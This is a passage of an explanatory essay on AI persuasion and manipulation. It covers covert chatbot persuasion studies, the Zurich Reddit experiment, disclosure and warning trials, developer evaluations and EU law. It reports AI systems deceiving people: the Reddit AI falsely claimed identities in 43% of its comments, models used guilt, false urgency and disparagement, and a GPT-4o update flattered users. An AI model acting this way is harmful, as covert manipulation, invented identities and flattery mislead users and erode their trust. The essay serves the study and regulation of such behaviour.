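Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point in support for the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points.

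The covert effect may even be zero. If the groups were about equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, so the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations before any adjustment for people's earlier answers. Even at the top of the plausible range, the covert effect would be only about a third as large as the effect of the open conversation.

One likely reason for the difference is that people seldom discuss economic policy with an assistant. If the topic came up with only one user in ten, an effect of 10 points on those users would average 1 point across all users. A chatbot that hides its attempt to persuade is also limited in what it can say, since a user would notice if a question about prices brought a long list of arguments against their politics. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade, and its obvious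 purpose may have encouraged some people to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

The experiment can't show how much each of these reasons mattered. A chatbot that kept bringing up the policy might have changed more minds, or it might have annoyed people into leaving. Chen and colleagues had expected chatbots to become more persuasive as users came to trust them, but covert arguments were still ineffective after eight weeks of use.

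Kalla and his co-authors conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Their results support this conclusion for assistants that wait for a political topic to come up, although they tested only one policy.

### The Reddit experiment

People on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView ask for opposing arguments, so a persuader doesn't have to find a willing audience. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers covertly posted AI-written replies there from 34 accounts.

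For each post, AI models drafted 16 replies, and another model chose the best one in a tournament. The researchers posted the winner after a random delay. They tailored some replies to the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which language models guessed from the person's earlier posts. Other replies came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned "deltas", which users award when a comment changes their view.

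Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify the tactics in 1,532 of the AI's comments that the forum's moderators had released. The AI falsely claimed an identity, such as a profession or personal history, in 43% of the comments. It referred to the other person's identity in 46% and cited outside sources, such as laws or research, in 75%. It disagreed with or corrected the poster in 93% and conceded something in 73%.

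The paper's timeline shows that the researchers had finished collecting data before they contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, although the paper calls the experiment "discontinued". The moderators told the forum's users on 26 April. Users objected that nobody had asked for their consent, that the AI had invented identities, and that the researchers had profiled people from their posts. Reddit banned the accounts, and the study's leader received a formal warning. The preprint is no longer available. Because the researchers already had their data, the protests mainly stopped the results from being published.

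News articles such as Gülen (2025), in *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI’s quiet power to persuade*, reported that the AI changed more minds than human commenters did. There are several reasons to doubt the comparison:

- Nobody randomly assigned posts to AI or human commenters. People choose which posts to answer and may put little effort into a comment, while the AI always posted the best of 16 drafts.
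- The released comments don't identify which model or method produced each one, and they don't include the human replies from the same discussions.
- Some users questioned whether the researchers could know that the people they were persuading were human.

Jaidka and Ahmed's analysis is better evidence of how AI presents itself as credible than of which tactics work. The AI had instructions not to prioritise ethics, so a chatbot with ordinary instructions might have lied less.

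### Public dislike and rival persuaders

The Reddit users were angry after the fact, but Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked people beforehand how they would feel about such contact. Participants, 1,800 in the US and 1,800 in the UK, named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the opposing side that wanted to contact them. The researchers randomly varied whether the contact would come from a person or an AI chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or persuade.

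People found contact by AI less acceptable than contact by a person, by over half a point on a seven-point scale in both countries. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. An openly persuasive aim had similar negative effects, which were no larger when AI made the contact.

Using AI had no detectable effect on how willing people were to take part. In the UK, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to AI than to a human campaigner, so chatbots might reach some voters whom canvassers can't. But stated willingness is a poor guide to behaviour. The average answer was near the middle of the scale, while fewer than 2% of voters replied to the campaign texts. Dislike of AI may therefore harm a campaign's reputation and its chances of reaching people again more than it harms the first attempt to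 reach them.

Opponents can use the same technology. Costello and colleagues found in experiments that a correction could reverse the effect of an AI that had promoted a conspiracy theory. Rival campaigns can also cancel each other out even if they talk to different people. If each party's chatbot wins over 1,000 voters from the other side, neither party gains overall. The same is true if training raises both numbers to 1,300, even though AI has then influenced more people. Training helps a party only if its rival falls behind or reaches fewer voters.

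### Persuaders who already have an audience

Large platforms and popular assistants don't face most of these limits. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. A 1-point change among them would be about 1.2 million changed opinions, far more than the 57,000 votes that advertising a chatbot to half of American adults might gain. This is only an illustration, because the covert effect may be zero and many of those users don't live in the US. But a company with that many users could have a large total influence even if its effect on each person were too small for a study of 3,160 people to detect.

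Covert persuasion can also work much better when people have asked for advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book with a search engine or an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. About 61% of people chose a sponsored book when the assistant tried to persuade them to, compared with 22% of those who used the search engine.

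The task suited the assistants because everybody was already looking for a book, so they never had to wait for the subject to come up. Few people have a firm opinion about a book they haven't read, and choosing one is easier than giving up a political belief. People's choices were also recorded within minutes, so a company could use them as a reward in training. Covert influence therefore looks much easier in commercial recommendations than in politics.

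Developers can also train AI to reach more people. They can quickly and cheaply record whether someone opens or replies to a message, and Meta has already used clicks to train a model that writes advertisements. Chen and colleagues improved recruitment even in a small test, where offering $1 cut the total cost of a conversation from $3.68 to $2.64. A campaign could use one model to attract people and another to persuade them, but the extra people might be less interested and harder to convince.

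## Can measurement also be used to detect and limit manipulation?

Companies can use randomised experiments to find out which chatbot persuades best, and almost the same experiments can test ways to protect listeners. The experimenter keeps the message the same and varies what people know before they hear it. If a chatbot moves opinions by 12 points in a group that saw no warning and by 6 in a group that saw one, the warning has halved the chatbot's effect.

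Testing a defence can take fewer people than comparing two messages. With the standard deviation of 15 points used earlier, detecting a drop of 6 points takes about 100 people in each group, compared with 3,500 for a difference of 1 point between two messages. But a persuader who can also run experiments may find messages that work on people who have seen the warning.

### Labels, disclosures and warnings

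The simplest defence, telling people that AI wrote a message, may not make the message less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, asked Americans to read an AI-written argument about one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. The researchers randomly told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The arguments moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. The labels made no significant difference, even though over 90% of people believed them. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, notes that the data come from 2024 and that the texts were deliberately factual and logical, which may have made readers less suspicious.

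Some earlier studies had suggested that labelling arguments as AI-written makes them less persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human-written. But ratings of a message are a poor guide to whether it changes minds, so people may give a labelled argument a lower rating and still be persuaded by it.

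In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a label and a fuller disclosure in live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each chatted with GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 policies. The chatbot had instructions to persuade them with facts and to hide that aim. One group got no disclosure, and another saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. The third group saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for and the instruction to conceal its goal.

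| What people saw | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% in every group knew this, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. People did learn something new from the instructions, but the experiment can't show whether they reacted to the persuasive aim itself or to the campaign's wish to hide it.

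A much less specific warning also worked. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, people then discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Overall, the warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. Also telling some people in the second experiment which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference. The warnings didn't significantly reduce general trust in AI.

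The warnings may have removed an even larger share of the AI's influence. The models argued against most people's starting position, and people who give extreme answers tend to give more moderate ones when asked again, so some of the change may have happened without persuasion. If that accounted for 2 points of an 8-point change, a warning that cut the change to 4 points would have removed 4 of the 6 points the AI caused, or two-thirds of its effect rather than half.

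Neither study tested a persuader that could adapt. In the UK experiment, the chatbot had no information about which disclosure the listener had seen. A model trained on people who had read a warning might learn to admit its bias at the start to seem honest. Warnings may also lose their effect once people have seen them many times.

### Do warnings weaken honest arguments too?

A score based only on how much a warning reduces persuasion has the same limitation as a reward based only on changed beliefs. It can't distinguish a warning that helps people spot weak arguments from one that makes them distrust everything. The table uses invented numbers to show how these two warnings might differ.

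| | Change after accurate arguments | Change after misleading arguments |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 10 points | 10 points |
| Warning that causes general distrust | 5 points | 5 points |
| Warning that improves judgement | 9 points | 3 points |

To tell these warnings apart, researchers would have to test each one with both accurate and misleading persuaders, which neither of the 2026 studies did. The literacy warning's effect did not vary detectably across topics or between factual and emotional appeals, which is weak evidence that it causes general distrust. But a factual appeal can still be misleading, and Orchinik and Rand leave the effect on beneficial persuasion to future research.

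*Just the Facts* is more encouraging, because warning people of the AI's aim made no clear difference to how well the AI debunked conspiracy theories. But the experiment could have missed a reduction of up to half, about as large as those in the two political studies, so it can't rule out that warnings substantially weaken accurate persuasion.

Disclosure also puts honest campaigns at a disadvantage. In the UK experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A health agency that disclosed its aims might face the same reaction, while a fraudster would leave the disclosure out. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue for making disclosure binding and auditable. A general warning from a school or a chatbot company doesn't depend on the persuader's honesty.

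### How AI companies test for manipulation

Developers can test what a model does to people's beliefs and behaviour, or count how often it uses manipulative tactics. Google DeepMind does both. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Under the current version (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm. The company still calls the threshold exploratory.

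Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied the threshold. In a study of 610 people, some chatted with a model that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative tactics it could use, while others read cards with common arguments. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective. The company relied mainly on effectiveness and concluded that the model was below the threshold.

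The study could have missed a real increase. Even if 421 people chatted with each model, the usual formula suggests that the study could reliably detect only differences of nearly 10 percentage points or more in an outcome such as signing a petition. The report also doesn't explain how large a change would count as "substantial". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) again assesses the model against the threshold and includes independent external testing.

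The company's larger study of 10,101 people shows why it makes sense to measure both tactics and effects. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to look for eight manipulative tactics, such as false urgency, in the conversations about public policy. When they instructed Gemini 3 Pro to use such tactics, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When they gave it only a goal and an instruction not to deceive, 8.8% did. Yet the two versions were often about equally good at changing beliefs and behaviour.

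Appeals to guilt and fear may have backfired, since they were associated with less change, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt when a listener was already resisting. A company that counted only tactics would have rated the first version over three times as manipulative without learning that it had little extra effect, and a company that measured only the effect would have missed most of the difference in how the two versions treated people.

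xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a test that measures neither. Grok 4.20 had to get another AI model to say a codeword within 15 turns without using the word itself or letting the other model guess it. It won 8% of the games, down from 13% for Grok 4, and xAI concluded that its persuasive abilities posed no significant risk. But Grok 4.20 was also one of the models that argued against the champion debaters in the 2026 experiments, in which the AI systems were more persuasive on average. Losing a word game against a machine evidently reveals little about a model's effect on people. xAI does test for some relevant tactics elsewhere in the same document, including flattery and lying under pressure.

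OpenAI used to track persuasion as one of four categories in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks. It removed the category in April 2025 and said it would address persuasion in other ways, including its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Ten days later it finished releasing a GPT-4o update, which it soon withdrew because the model flattered users. The old tests would probably not have caught that problem, because they measured how convincing the model's arguments were.

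In 2024, Anthropic measured how its models' written arguments changed people's opinions. In its Responsible Scaling Policy that October, the company said persuasion was not yet understood well enough for it to make commitments. Its system cards since 2025 have relied more on automated audits, in which one model stages conversations and another looks for behaviour such as deception and sycophancy. These audits measure tactics but not how they affect people.

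Companies also decide for themselves what the results mean. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

### What the law forbids

The European Union has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. Under Article 5 of its AI Act, the main ban applies when four conditions hold:

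1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, people make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, and it also requires significant harm. A companion app that uses guilt to keep someone talking for another minute would therefore probably fall outside both bans.

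Article 50 of the same law, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. This kind of disclosure made no difference to persuasion in the UK experiment. EU rules on political advertising go further by requiring the sponsor's name and, for targeted advertisements, an explanation of why a person is seeing them. But according to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, those rules don't cover chatbots.

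The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers should assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed the code, so OpenAI has agreed to assess the risk in Europe even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues note that the code, like Article 5, defines manipulation mainly by its harmful results. They argue that developers also need to look for manipulative methods, since a company can observe these before releasing a model.

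Rules on interface design can be easier to apply because they focus on how a product works. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, and a regulator does not have to show significant harm. But a chatbot on its own website may not count as an online platform. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission relies mainly on general laws against unfair and deceptive practices. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the commission's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel.

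### Proving that one person was manipulated

The third condition in Article 5 depends on what people would have done otherwise. A randomised experiment shows this for a group, but not for any individual in it.

Suppose 1,000 people discuss an insurance policy with an honest chatbot and 500 buy it. Another 1,000 talk to a manipulative version and 560 buy it. If the manipulation deterred nobody, it caused about 60 of the 560 purchases, or 11%, but nobody can tell which ones. A court that asked whether manipulation more likely than not caused a particular purchase would have to reject every buyer's claim, even though the company probably sold dozens of policies through manipulation.

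Larger effects make individual claims easier to support. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 61% of people chose a sponsored book with the persuasive assistant and 22% with the search engine. If the assistant dissuaded nobody from choosing a sponsored book, it caused about 64% of the sponsored choices, so more likely than not it caused any given one. But choosing the wrong e-book is hardly significant harm, and the experiment doesn't show how many people would have chosen a sponsored book after honest advice.

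For Article 5, the relevant comparison is between a chatbot that uses the forbidden technique and the same chatbot without it. Akbulut and colleagues came close to making that comparison and often found no significant difference. Then a regulator could show that the company had used manipulative tactics, but not that the tactics had changed anyone's decision.

Article 5 allows regulators to consider effects on groups, which makes averages more useful as evidence. The test in consumer law is often whether a practice is likely to mislead a typical customer, which avoids the problem. Experiments will seldom provide direct evidence of severe harm, because researchers can't ethically cause it. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, used fictional investments and supplements, and small bonuses.

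### Who can run the experiments?

Outsiders can often detect manipulative tactics without a company's help. Researchers found guilt trips in companion apps just by saying goodbye to the chatbots. But this method could miss a chatbot that manipulates only a few vulnerable users, as the model did in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, because it might not manipulate the researchers.

Measuring effects on real users is harder, because detecting small effects takes tens of thousands of people. A company with millions of users can assign them to two versions of a chatbot in a day, and it already records what they do. Outside researchers have had to persuade a company to cooperate, pay people to install browser extensions, or build their own chatbot. The Zurich team instead experimented on Reddit by deceiving the forum's users.

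The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers the right to request unpublished data from the largest platforms and search engines to study risks to society. The data could help them find users whom a system treats differently. But researchers still can't randomise what people see, so they can't tell whether a chatbot makes its heaviest users lonely or lonely people use it more.

A company could tell the two explanations apart with its own A/B tests if it measured loneliness as well as time spent. The same tests could show whether a tactic works mainly on vulnerable users, but a company that found this would have a commercial reason to keep the tactic and a legal reason not to publish the result.
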